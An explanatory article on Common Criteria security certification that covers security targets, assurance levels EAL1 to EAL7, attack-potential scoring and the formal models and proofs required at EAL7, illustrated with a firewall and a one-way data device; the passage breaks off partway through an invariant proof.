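# Common Criteria assurance levels, formal verification at level 7, and the certification of AI software

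## What a Common Criteria evaluation examines and who carries it out

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, also known as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for checking the security of IT products such as operating systems, databases, firewalls and smart cards. The vendor describes in writing how the product protects data, and against whom. An accredited laboratory, which the vendor normally chooses and pays, checks the product against that description. A certification body, which may be a government agency or an accredited company, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

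A government agency that buys a firewall cannot realistically audit its internals, so it relies on the certificate. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's survey of evaluation failures, gives this as the reason the system exists. It also notes that in the United States, certification determines which products may go into national security systems. More than thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), whose members accept one another's certificates up to a limit.

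Evaluations differ greatly in depth. The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, each a fixed package of evidence and checking. The vendor must supply mathematical proofs only at the highest levels.

### The product, the claim and the requirements

Suppose a vendor wants to sell a network firewall to a ministry. The appliance filters traffic between the internet and an office network, keeps a log, and has a web page where administrators set the rules. It also contains a remote-access server and connects to a dashboard in the vendor's cloud.

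The vendor first defines the target of evaluation (TOE), which may be the whole product or part of it. Everything outside the TOE is the operational environment. Our vendor includes the packet filter, the log and the administrators' page in the TOE, but leaves out the remote-access server and the cloud dashboard. The laboratory will therefore not examine those two, even if most customers use them every day.

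The security target is the document against which the laboratory will judge this one product. The Common Criteria Portal's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out the target's core reasoning in its general model. The vendor lists threats (someone on the internet reaches an office file server through a port left open by mistake), the owner's policies (every rule change must leave a record) and assumptions (the appliance stands in a locked room). The vendor then derives objectives from these for the TOE (the firewall must pass only traffic that its rules permit) and for its environment (the ministry must keep the room locked). The vendor must trace each objective back to a threat, policy or assumption, and justify the tracing.

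Assumptions deserve a careful reading, because a vendor can use them to keep security functions out of the evaluation. Patel points out that if the security target leaves the checking of administrators' passwords to a company directory server outside the boundary, the evaluators assume that authentication works.

The objectives for the TOE lead to functional requirements, which state what the security functions must do. Part 2 of the standard catalogues these requirements as templates, with blanks to fill in and lists to choose from. For the log, the vendor fills in the audit record template with the events that the firewall will record, such as rule changes and failed logins.

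Assurance requirements come from a separate catalogue in Part 3. They cover the evidence and checks that give people grounds to believe the functions work. For a firewall, dropping packets that no rule permits is a functional requirement. Assurance requirements include a developer's specification of every security interface and an independent test by the laboratory. Two firewalls can therefore have identical functions but very different assurance. Each assurance component has a code. In ADV_FSP.6, ADV is the class (development), FSP is the family (functional specification), and 6 is the component's position within the family, where higher-numbered components are more demanding.

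A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for a category of products, independent of how any one vendor builds them. Without one, each vendor would write its security target from scratch, and a ministry comparing three firewalls would face three different sets of claims. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a profile for web browsers, which covers secure cookie handling, deletion of browsing data and isolation of the process that renders the page.

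A security target can conform to a profile in three ways. Under exact conformance, it takes its requirements only from the profile. Strict conformance lets the vendor add more. Demonstrable conformance lets the vendor solve the same security problem in an equivalent or more restrictive way. The United States scheme has replaced the seven assurance levels with exact conformance, while European profiles commonly specify one of the levels.

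### Informal, semiformal and formal description

Much of the evidence consists of descriptions of the product, which the standard divides into three styles. The firewall's basic rule, that it drops anything it has no instruction to accept, can illustrate all three.

In an informal description, that English sentence is the specification. Anyone can read it, but it doesn't specify what happens when two rules match the same packet and disagree. A semiformal description uses a restricted notation with a defined meaning. The vendor might give a table with fixed columns for source, destination, port and action, and resolve conflicts by stating that the first matching row decides.

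A formal description uses a notation with mathematical semantics, in which people can carry out proofs. Let R be an ordered list of rules, where each rule has a condition on packets and an action, accept or drop. For a packet p, define decide(R, p) as follows:

- If R is empty, decide(R, p) = drop.
- If R begins with a rule r and p meets the condition of r, decide(R, p) is the action of r.
- If R begins with r and p does not meet its condition, decide(R, p) = decide(R′, p), where R′ is the list R without r.

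The property to prove is that whenever decide(R, p) = accept, the list R contains a rule whose condition p meets and whose action is accept. The proof is by induction on the length of R. If R is empty, the decision is always drop, so the property holds. Otherwise, R consists of a first rule r followed by a shorter list R′. If p meets the condition of r, the decision is the action of r, so when the decision is accept, r is the required rule. If p does not meet the condition, the decision comes from R′, for which the property already holds, and the rule found there also belongs to R.

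This short argument covers every possible packet and every possible list of rules, which no test campaign could do. But the proof applies only to the function `decide`. The program in the appliance may still compare port numbers wrongly, so someone has to show by other means that the program matches the function.

The style required rises with the level. Ferreira and colleagues describe a range from informal design description at EAL2 to formal specification at EAL7.

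### From application to certificate

Combitech, a Swedish company, runs both a laboratory and a certification body under the European Union's scheme (the EUCC). Its published procedures name four parties (Combitech, 2026). The sponsor applies for certification, pays for it and signs the contracts. The developer builds the product and produces the evidence. The laboratory evaluates the product, and the certification body oversees the laboratory. Sponsor and developer are often the same firm, so people usually call them the vendor. The procedures require Combitech's laboratory and certification body to stay strictly independent of each other, even though they share an owner.

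The laboratory can begin with the security target, because a muddled claim would make all later work pointless. Evaluators check that it is consistent and that it matches any protection profile it claims. They then examine the vendor's documents, including a functional specification, which must describe the firewall's interfaces precisely enough for an evaluator to compare each one with the claims. Patel reports that vendors often submit a specification assembled from data sheets, which describes the product's purpose but not what its interfaces do. The vendor must also show that the version number in the documents belongs to the firmware image the laboratory has.

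The evaluators then install the firewall by following the vendor's guides, since customers will have nothing else to go by. The resulting setup is the evaluated configuration. They send traffic that the firewall's rules should block and traffic that the rules should allow. If the firewall uses certificates to set up encrypted connections, they may build broken certificate chains and monitor the network to see whether the firewall rejects them for the right reason. They also search for vulnerabilities, and how much effort they put in depends on the assurance level. A companion standard, the Common Evaluation Methodology (ISO/IEC 18045), divides all this into work units, and the evaluators must complete and document each one.

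The laboratory reports problems to the vendor, who corrects a document, changes the product, or amends the security target. An amended security target may need another review. When the evaluation is complete, the laboratory gives an overall verdict of pass or fail and justifies it in an evaluation technical report.

That report goes to the certification body. Under Combitech's procedures, the certifier reads the laboratory's reports throughout the evaluation, may watch the product tests, and from EAL3 upwards normally accompanies the evaluators on visits to the developer's site. The certifier can reject a verdict that is not well founded. If the certifier is satisfied, the certification body writes a certification report and issues the certificate.

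| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection profile | A government body or a technical community | Anyone |
| Security target | The vendor | Anyone, sometimes with confidential parts removed |
| Design documents and, where required, source code | The vendor | The laboratory and the certification body |
| Evaluation technical report | The laboratory | The certification body; not the public |
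| Certification report and certificate | The certification body | Anyone |

A buyer sees the claim and a summary of the result, but not the detailed record of the evaluation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* says that a certificate must always come with its certification report and security target. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to publish the security target for every EUCC certificate, with an English version.

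### What a certificate covers

An accredited laboratory examines one version of the firewall, in one configuration, against one security target, and the certification body reviews that examination before certifying the product. As Patel points out, the certificate does not mean that the firewall has no vulnerabilities, and it does not cover functions outside the boundary, other configurations, or the next software release.

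European law applies the same narrow reading. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets up the EUCC, requires a vendor to promise that every unit it sells with reference to the certificate is "strictly identical" to the one that was certified. The vendor may advertise the product as certified only within the scope of the certificate, which is normally valid for at most five years.

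Because certification applies to one version of a product, installing a security update can leave an administrator with an uncertified version. In May 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page carried an alert about a vulnerability in NetScaler, a network gateway from Citrix. The vulnerability affected a certified build, 13.1-37.241. The Centre advised users to move to build 13.1-37.262 or later, and added that the newer version had no Common Criteria certification.

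The Common Criteria Portal also warns that the framework is flexible enough to be misused, and that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable methods "can result in meaningless evaluation results". The standard does not cover the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms, or an organisation's staffing and procedures. The security target is therefore the first thing to read, because the certificate means little without it.

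### From the Orange Book to the 2026 edition

The idea of grading computer security, with mathematical proof required for the top grade, is older than the Common Criteria. In the early 1980s, the US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. Its classes ran from D up to A1, and each combined a set of security features with a degree of assurance. A1 required the same features as the class below it, and added chiefly a formal specification and verification of the design.

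France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published their own Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) in 1990. The Orange Book had tied security features to assurance levels, but under ITSEC a vendor could choose its own features, state them in a security target, and have a laboratory evaluate them at any level from E0 to E6. E6 required formal methods, and the Mondex electronic cash card reached it with proofs in Z, a mathematical specification language. The Common Criteria adopted ITSEC's separation of features from assurance, along with the terms "security target" and "target of evaluation".

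A vendor selling on both sides of the Atlantic now needed two evaluations, and Canada also had its own criteria. During the 1990s the six governments merged their standards into the Common Criteria, and in 1998 a first group of countries agreed to recognise one another's certificates.

For most of the 2010s and after, laboratories worked with version 3.1, last revised in 2017. The 2022 edition was the first major revision since then. It brought exact conformance into the standard, added a Part 4 on how to write evaluation methods for particular technologies, and moved the seven levels into a new Part 5. The CCRA's member governments produced earlier versions, which then became ISO standards. For the 2022 edition, ISO and its partner body, the IEC, developed the text first and the CCRA published it afterwards.

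The 2022 text had many mistakes, and by March 2026 its list of errata and interpretations had grown to 263 pages. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) complained to the responsible ISO working group that this made the standard hard to apply and asked for a corrected edition as early as possible.

That edition appeared in April and May 2026. ISO/IEC (2026) lists only two main changes to Part 3, which covers assurance. Editors updated the terminology and added a missing developer action, ADV_SPM.1.7D. SPM is the family for formal security policy models, and the D marks something the developer must do. The correction is small, but it affects the component that matters most to anyone planning formal work. According to *CC:2022 & CEM:2022* (2023), a summary by the laboratory atsec, that component had already begun in 2022 to require a formal model of the product's security functionality.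 A vendor preparing such a model has good reason to read the 2026 text, even if its certificate will cite an older one. ISO/IEC (2026) offers Part 5, which contains the assurance levels, free of charge.

Larger questions remain for a later revision. *WG3_LIAISON_STATEMENT_TO_CCUF_Nurnberg_March_2026* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026) describes a study of whether the concept of a target of evaluation, which assumes a product installed on the customer's premises, fits cloud services and AI.

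Certification still uses the 2022 edition. JISEC, the Japanese scheme, tells applicants to use it on its *CC/CEM* page. Combitech's procedures of July 2026, issued after the new edition came out, list only version 3.1 and the 2022 edition. The European Commission's regulation cites the 2022 standards by year, so the EUCC cannot move to the new text unless the regulation is amended. The CCRA and ISO were also still discussing copyright wording in March 2026, which matters because vendors copy passages of the standard into their security targets.

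Version 3.1 is also still in limited use. The Common Criteria Portal's *Publications* page gives 30 June 2024 as the last date for starting an evaluation under it, though Japan has made exceptions for some protection profiles whose replacements are late. The EUCC allows certificates based on version 3.1 until 31 December 2027. Until then, two new European certificates can be based on different editions, so a buyer comparing them needs to check which edition each one names.

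## How to read an assurance level

An assurance level is shorthand for a fixed list of assurance components. A certificate at EAL4 means the laboratory checked the product against the 24 components that Part 5 of the standard lists for that level. EAL7 has 26. A level includes at most one component from each family and covers all of their dependencies.

The table gives the component numbers for eight families, taken from the 2022 edition on the Common Criteria Portal. A dash means the level requires nothing from that family.

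| Family | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Design (ADV_TDS) | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Implementation (ADV_IMP) | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Internal structure (ADV_INT) | – | – | – | – | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Security policy model (ADV_SPM) | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Depth of the vendor's tests (ATE_DPT) | – | – | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
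| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The remaining families cover such things as the user guides, the security target itself, delivery to the customer and security at the development site.

The numbers are comparable only within a row, so AVA_VAN.3 cannot be ranked against ADV_TDS.4. Where a number repeats from one column to the next, the higher level requires the same component in that family. Independent testing, for instance, stays at component 2 from EAL2 to EAL6. A few components belong to no level. For example, the catalogue contains ADV_INT.1, but the row for internal structure begins at 2.

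These numbers should stay the same for some time. The new edition of Part 5, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the seven levels and their names, and its 2024 draft had the same numbers in its table.

### From EAL1 to EAL5

At EAL1, "functionally tested", the evaluators test the firewall as a customer would receive it, against a description of its interfaces, and search public sources for known vulnerabilities. The security target can be short, because the vendor may state the functional requirements without deriving them from threats. According to the standard, this level is for cases where the threats are not serious, and a laboratory should be able to do the work cheaply and without the vendor's help.

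EAL2, "structurally tested", requires the vendor's cooperation. The vendor writes a full security target, describes the basic design and hands over its own test results. The evaluators then repeat a sample of those tests. The vendor must also explain how the product prevents anyone from tampering with or bypassing its security functions (the security architecture, ADV_ARC). For the firewall, this includes an argument that no packet can reach the office network without passing through the filter. The standard recommends EAL2 where people need low to moderate assurance and the full development record is not readily available, as with an older product.

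Many of the requirements EAL3 adds concern how the vendor works. The vendor must document the security of its development site and define a life-cycle model for developing and maintaining the product. Its tests must cover the main parts of the design as well as the outer interfaces. The vulnerability component is the same as at EAL2, and the evaluators still see no source code. According to the standard, a conscientious developer can reach this level without changing sound existing practices much.

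EAL4, "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", is the first level that requires source code. The vendor provides the code for all the security functionality, and the evaluators study part of it. The design description must now cover individual modules. A guide to vulnerability assessment by IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, describes a check that only becomes possible at this level. When a compiler optimises a program, it may delete code that looks redundant but has a security purpose. An evaluator who has the source code and knows the compiler can look for such cases.

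The search for vulnerabilities also becomes broader at EAL4, which requires AVA_VAN.3. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) requires evaluators working to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 to know what appears in security bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they are also expected to search conference papers and university theses. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level at which retrofitting an existing product line is likely to be economically feasible, and recommends it for ordinary commercial products that need moderate to high assurance.

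EAL5 is for products whose developers probably had that level in mind from the start. The vendor must describe the interfaces and the design in a semiformal notation, give the security functionality a well-structured internal design, and test down to the level of modules. The evaluators must plan their search for vulnerabilities, stating which evidence they will examine and how. The 2022 edition mistakenly named this level "semi-formally verified designed and tested". CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) deleted "verified", which belongs only in the names of EAL6 and EAL7.

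### The steps to EAL6 and EAL7

Between EAL5 and EAL6, ten components change. The vendor must:

- map all of the source code for the security functionality to the design (ADV_IMP.2)
- keep the internal structure as simple as possible (ADV_INT.3)
- complete the semiformal design description (ADV_TDS.5)
- test more thoroughly and in a justified order (ATE_COV.3 and ATE_FUN.2)
- tighten its configuration management, site security and coding standards (ALC_CMC.5, ALC_DVS.2 and ALC_TAT.3)

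The vulnerability component rises from AVA_VAN.4 to AVA_VAN.5, the highest in its family. The tenth change is ADV_SPM.1, the formal policy model, which no lower level requires. The vendor must write a mathematical model and prove that it has certain security properties.

Part 5 of the 2022 edition still described the formal model as a model of "select" security policies, so a vendor might have modelled only the firewall's packet rule. The CCMB's mandatory corrections align the wording for EAL6 and EAL7 with the 2022 component, which calls for a model of the security functionality. The properties to prove come from the functional requirements and objectives in the security target. The European Union has added a separate interpretation of ADV_SPM.1 to its scheme to help with the change of edition.

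The step from EAL6 to EAL7 changes five components:

| Subject | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | ADV_FSP.5: semiformal | ADV_FSP.6: semiformal, with a formal specification as well |
| Design | ADV_TDS.5: semiformal, down to modules | ADV_TDS.6: the same, with a formal description of the high-level design |
| Life-cycle model | ALC_LCD.1: defined by the vendor | ALC_LCD.2: measurable |
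| Depth of the vendor's tests | ATE_DPT.3: down to modules | ATE_DPT.4: down to the implementation |
| Independent testing | ATE_IND.2: a sample of the vendor's tests | ATE_IND.3: all of the vendor's tests |

Two of the five changes are about formal description, and one of them also makes the policy model harder to satisfy. ADV_SPM.1 has the same number at both levels, but the vendor must also show that the functional specification preserves the properties proved for the model. With the semiformal specification of EAL6, a semiformal demonstration is enough. At EAL7 there is a formal specification, so CCMB expects a formal proof. (The 2022 text had the two component numbers the wrong way round here, which the corrections also fixed.)

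Only the high-level design is formal. The modules below it have a semiformal description, and the evidence for the source code consists of mapping, review and tests. The level's name, "formally verified design and tested", is accurate if read literally, because the verification concerns the design.

The change in independent testing may be smaller in practice than it looks. According to the CCMB methodology, evaluators will usually find it easier to run a vendor's whole test suite than to pick a sample when the tests are automated. A laboratory may therefore already run every test at EAL4. The difference is larger for products whose tests need manual work or special hardware.

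The other 21 components, including AVA_VAN.5, are identical at EAL6 and EAL7. EAL7 therefore requires no greater resistance to attack than EAL6. It adds evidence that the design is right, some of it in the form of proof. That evidence may still help the laboratory find more flaws, because evaluators following the methodology use all the development documents in their search.

A reader of older certificates also needs to know which edition of the criteria was used. *Guide for the Transition from CC v2.3 to CC v3.1 for ADV* (2008), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), compares the development requirements of the two versions. Version 2.3 required a policy model from EAL4 upwards, and the most demanding component in that family from EAL5. Version 3.1 removed the requirement from every level below EAL6, but introduced a security architecture description from EAL2 upwards.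 An EAL5 certificate from 2005 therefore required different evidence from one issued in 2015, including a policy model that the later one did not need.

### Augmentation

A vendor can go beyond a level by adding a component from a family that the level leaves out, or by replacing a component with a higher one from the same family. The standard calls both augmentation, and people usually mark it with a plus sign after the level. The vendor has to justify the usefulness of whatever it adds.

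For example, the label "EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5" (EAL4+ for short) means that the vendor has replaced EAL4's usual AVA_VAN.3 with AVA_VAN.5, so the product must withstand the same strength of attacker as a product at EAL6 or EAL7. Everything else stays at EAL4. There is no policy model, the specification can be in ordinary prose, and the evaluators repeat only a sample of the vendor's tests.

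AVA_VAN.5 requires evaluators to make a planned search of all the development evidence in the package for vulnerabilities. At EAL4 that evidence includes the source code and the design down to modules. At EAL7 it also includes a formal model and formal specifications, so two products can both pass AVA_VAN.5 after searches of quite different depth.

A plus sign alone is of little use to a buyer, because it can stand for almost any addition. Combitech's *Current certifications* lists two Kyocera office printers at "EAL2 augmented with ALC_FLR.2". ALC_FLR is the family for flaw remediation, which covers how the vendor handles security flaws reported after the product is on sale. It is unrelated to how well the product resists attackers during the evaluation. It may matter more than a higher level to someone who will run the printers for years.

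No level includes flaw remediation, so even an EAL7 certificate without augmentation gives no assurance that the vendor has a procedure for handling reported flaws. No level includes ALC_TDA, a family for development artefacts, either. Under its highest component, the vendor rebuilds the product from the source code and explains any functional differences between the copy and the original. According to the standard, vendors often add both families to a level.

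The standard lets a vendor add components to an assurance level but not remove them. A vendor that completes all the formal and testing work for EAL7 but has no measurable life-cycle model cannot claim "EAL7 minus ALC_LCD.2". The correct label is EAL6 augmented with ADV_FSP.6, ADV_TDS.6, ATE_DPT.4 and ATE_IND.3. People would shorten this to EAL6+, which they would also write for a product that adds only flaw remediation to EAL6.

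Augmentation is also unavailable to a vendor whose security target claims exact conformance to a protection profile.

### How evaluators score an attack

The AVA_VAN components differ in how evaluators search for vulnerabilities and in how strong an attacker the product must withstand. The methodology measures that strength as attack potential, a sum of points for five factors. A higher score means a more difficult attack, which is better for the product.

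In an IPA example that suits the firewall, an expert finds an attack tool on the internet, modifies it, and breaks one of the claimed security functions within two weeks. Where the description leaves a factor open, the evaluator assumes whatever is worst for the product. The second column uses the points from the 2022 methodology.

| Factor | Range of points | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
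| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Two weeks | 2 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 3 (proficient), 6 (expert), 8 (several experts) | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public), 3 (restricted), 7 (sensitive), 11 (critical) | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited), 1 (easy), 4 (moderate), 10 (difficult) | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard), 4 (specialised), 7 (bespoke), 9 (several kinds of bespoke) | A modified tool, counted as specialised | 4 |
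| **Total** | | | **12** |

The evaluator then looks up the total. If the attack succeeds, this table shows which components the product can still meet:

| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential | Components the product still meets | Levels it can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | EAL1 to EAL4 |
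| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | EAL1 to EAL5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | EAL1 to EAL7 |

Twelve points fall in the Enhanced-Basic band, so the firewall meets AVA_VAN.2 but fails AVA_VAN.3. It can therefore be certified at EAL3 but not at EAL4. The evaluators know of a working attack, but EAL3 only requires the product to withstand easier ones.

If somebody then publishes a finished version of the tool, a person with ordinary technical skill can download it and break the same firewall in less than a day. IPA scores this attack at 3 points, all for expertise, and the firewall, though unchanged, fails at every level. IPA therefore tells evaluators to use up-to-date information each time and not to rely on their experience of similar products. The score behind a certificate was right on the day of the evaluation but may be too high a year later.

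In an example from the CCMB methodology, a vendor claims AVA_VAN.5, but the product fails because an attack rated at 21 points succeeds against it. Such an attack could involve an expert (6) with sensitive internal documents (7), specialised equipment (4), unlimited access (0) and up to a month of work (4). If the same attack took three months, elapsed time would count for 10 points and the total would be 27. The product would then pass AVA_VAN.5, which is the vulnerability requirement of EAL7. A product certified at the highest level can therefore have a known weakness, which evaluators call a residual vulnerability, provided that exploiting it takes more than a High attack potential.

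Evaluators also calculate values for the factors. In one example from the methodology, users log in at a terminal with a number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 3456 are not allowed. The evaluator assumes the weakest choice, four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers with no repeated digit, and removing the 14 rising or falling runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks after six failures, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without being locked out. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

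A layman could carry out this attack in a few days with standard equipment and no inside knowledge. The methodology gives it 1 point in total and describes it as too easy to count even as Basic. Both statements are slightly off by the methodology's own tables, which add a point for the "easy" access it mentions and place every score from 0 to 9 in the Basic band. Either way, a product that relied on this login would fail every AVA_VAN component.

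### How far to trust the score

According to the methodology, its point values "are not mathematically proven", and small judgements can decide a result. In the 12-point attack on the firewall, rating the attacker as proficient instead of expert would lower the total to 9, and the firewall would fail at every level instead of passing at EAL3. Evaluators may also choose values between those in the table, and they often estimate the effort of an attack without carrying it out in full.

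Evaluators must also consider combinations of vulnerabilities. One weakness may make another easier to exploit, so several vulnerabilities that each score well can together justify a lower rating. A single vulnerability can also have several attack scenarios. In IPA's example, an expert either spends a long time taking a product apart using public information, or obtains secret documents and works quickly. The evaluator must score each route, and the product must withstand all of them.

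Certification bodies can replace the general table with one for a particular technology. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has its own final table of factors and counts the samples of a device that an attacker needs. Another ENISA guidance document covers how using "open samples", devices whose secrets the evaluators already know, affects the score. For AI, the CCUF names ISO/IEC 25959, a standard on applying attack potential to deep learning. A score of 20 under one of these schemes does not necessarily represent the same difficulty as a 20 under the general table.

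Someone writing a security target or a protection profile can also do the calculation in reverse. They list the attacks that must not succeed, score each one, and take the highest result. If the most difficult attack has Moderate potential, the product needs at least AVA_VAN.4. Because this is only one component, the writer could add it to EAL4 instead of requiring the whole of EAL5.

### Why a higher level does not mean a more secure product

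The components other than AVA_VAN set out how much evidence the vendor must produce and how closely the laboratory must examine it. They provide little information about how well a product resists attack. AVA_VAN does cover resistance to attack, but only for attacks on the functions that the vendor has claimed.

Two firewalls can both be certified at EAL4 even though their vendors claimed different security functions. One vendor might claim packet filtering, logging and the administrator login, while the other claims only packet filtering and states in its security target that a separate server checks administrators' passwords. Both laboratories would examine the source code and run a focused search for vulnerabilities. A flaw that lets an attacker log in without a password would make the first product fail if the attack's difficulty score was low enough, because the login is a claimed function.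 The second laboratory might never look at the login, because it is outside the claim.

IPA describes the same effect for availability. If an attacker can stop a product from working without compromising any function in the security target, evaluators do not treat the problem as a vulnerability. A technical flaw also does not cause a product to fail evaluation if the operating conditions assumed in the security target, such as a locked server room, would prevent the attack.

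The same product can also be certified at different levels. Combitech lists the two Kyocera printer models twice, with consecutively numbered certificates. One certificate is at EAL2 and the other at EAL1, both with ALC_FLR.2, because each follows a different protection profile for office printers. The EAL1 certificate doesn't mean the printers are less secure, since both certificates cover the same models.

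Even the highest level can come with a narrow claim. According to the standard, EAL7 is currently practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality" that people can analyse formally in depth. A vendor who wants EAL7 for the firewall would probably have to limit the target of evaluation to the packet filter and exclude the administrators' web page. The evidence for the filter would then be much stronger than at EAL4, but an attacker who got in through the web page could still change the rules.

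## How to produce the formal evidence for level 7

A vendor seeking EAL7 describes the same product several times in increasing detail, starting with the claims in the security target and ending with the source code. The vendor must show that each description agrees with the one before, but only part of this work is formal.

| Description | Component | Required style | Link to the description above it |
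|---|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements and objectives | Security target | Prose and filled-in templates | – |
| Security policy model | ADV_SPM.1 | Formal | Explanatory text |
| Functional specification | ADV_FSP.6 | Semiformal, plus a formal version | Formal proof for the formal version, semiformal demonstration for the other |
| Design: subsystems | ADV_TDS.6 | Semiformal, plus a formal version | Formal proof |
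| Design: modules | ADV_TDS.6 | Semiformal | Mapping |
| Source code or hardware description | ADV_IMP.2 | Whatever form the developers use | Mapping |

A vendor can work through the rows from top to bottom, though a problem in a lower row often forces a change in a higher one.

This section illustrates the steps with an invented device that sits between a "low" network, such as an office network with internet access, and a "high" network that holds secrets. Messages may pass from low to high, but nothing may flow back. Real one-way devices have received EAL7 certification, and this one makes a good example because its main security rule fits in one sentence.

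### Choosing what to model

Under version 3.1, the vendor decided how much to model. ADV_SPM.1, in that version's assurance catalogue (Common Criteria, 2012), had a blank for the "list of policies that are formally modelled". A vendor could enter the information flow policy there and support its login and audit functions with ordinary evidence.

The 2022 edition no longer leaves the scope of the formal model open. According to the evaluation methodology in Common Criteria (2022), the model must cover every functional requirement in the security target, and the properties that the vendor proves must cover every security objective for the product. Evaluators must give a fail verdict if the vendor omits any of these. The methodology mentions authentication, privacy and non-repudiation as examples of requirements that now belong in the model, alongside the traditionally modelled access and flow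 rules.

CCMB renamed the family from "Security policy modelling" to "Formal TSF model", where TSF means the product's security functionality. But the introduction in the official corrections still describes the family as covering "selected SFRs", or selected functional requirements, which is wording left over from the older approach. The component requires the complete set, and a vendor should follow it rather than the introduction.

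The vendor still chooses what to model, but now does so when writing the security target, because the model must cover every requirement claimed there. If the vendor of the one-way device claims an administrator login and an audit log, the model must include accounts, passwords and log records. The vendor can avoid this by building a device with no settings to change and claiming only the flow rule.

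Vendors of chips and smart card platforms have less freedom, because their protection profiles already list many functional requirements. European certification bodies agreed a temporary exception for them. The Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024) says this is because a complete model of a complex product takes a lot of effort to develop, prove and evaluate. Under the exception, a chip vendor must model at least the memory management and the code loader, if the chip has them. The vendor of a Java Card platform, which runs several applications on one card, must model at least the firewall between applications.

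The resulting certificate gives two assurance levels, one for the whole product and one for the parts with a formal model. The exception for each profile lasts until its owner has an updated version certified, or until the European recognition agreement behind it (SOG-IS) ends. Owners of other profiles can propose their own minimum scope. The one-way device follows none of the listed profiles, so its vendor has to model everything it claims.

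### Writing the security policy model

For ADV_SPM.1 in its corrected 2022 form, the vendor supplies:

- a formal model of the security functionality
- formal properties that express the security objectives
- a proof that the model has these properties
- evidence that the properties also hold for the functional specification
- a text that explains all of this
- the tools used for the models and proofs

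CCMB added the last item in June 2024, as developer action ADV_SPM.1.7D. The methodology already listed the tools among the evidence, but the vendor did not have to provide them.

The standard doesn't prescribe a notation or a proof tool. The vendor may use any well-founded mathematical theory, combine several tools, or write proofs on paper. The vendor must identify each tool by version and justify trusting it. If the vendor builds the model in one tool and proves its properties in another, it must also justify the translation between them.

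The explanatory text takes considerable work to write. The vendor uses it to describe the notation, give reasons for its modelling choices, and provide step-by-step instructions for repeating the proofs. The vendor must also list every assertion used without proof and identify the parts of the model that represent the operational environment. This text is also the only link between the formal model and the security target, because the target is in ordinary language and nobody can prove mathematically that the model captures it.

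A model may be more abstract than the requirements as long as this doesn't affect the properties. In the Common Criteria methodology's example of a model that is too abstract, the security target requires access control for each individual user, but the model only distinguishes groups of users. Such a model is inaccurate, however good its proofs are.

#### The model of the one-way device

Suppose the security target for the device has two objectives:

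- Order: the high side receives no message twice or out of order.
- One way: nothing that the high side does affects what the low side receives.

The state of the model is a pair (n, q). The number n counts the messages that the low side has sent. The queue q contains the messages waiting for the high side, each paired with its number. At the start n = 0 and q is empty. Three kinds of input are possible:

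- send(m), from the low side. The device replies to the low side with the number n + 1, puts the pair (n + 1, m) at the end of q, and increases n by one.
- take, from the high side. The device removes the first pair from q and gives it to the high side. If q is empty, the high side gets the answer "nothing". The number n does not change.
- push(x), from the high side. The device discards x and changes nothing.

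The input push(x) represents any attempt to send data in the forbidden direction.

#### Proving that no insecure state is reachable

In version 3.1, the vendor had to define security for the product and give "a formal proof that the TOE cannot reach a state that is not secure". The usual method is an invariant proof. Call the set of secure states Sec, and let step(s, i) be the state that follows from state s after input i. The vendor proves two facts:

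- The initial state belongs to Sec.
- If s belongs to Sec, then step(s, i) also belongs to Sec, for every input i.

Every reachable state is then secure, by induction on the number of inputs. Before any input, the product is in the initial state, which is secure. If it is in a secure state after k inputs, the next input takes it to a secure state.

For the order objective, define a state of the device as secure if the numbers in q rise from front to back and none of them is greater than n. The empty queue at the start satisfies this. For the rest, take any secure state and look at each input:

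- After send(m), the new number n + 1 is greater than every number already in q, since none of those exceeds n. The numbers therefore still rise. None exceeds the new count, which is also n + 1.
- After take, q has lost its first pair or was already empty. What remains still rises, and n is the same.
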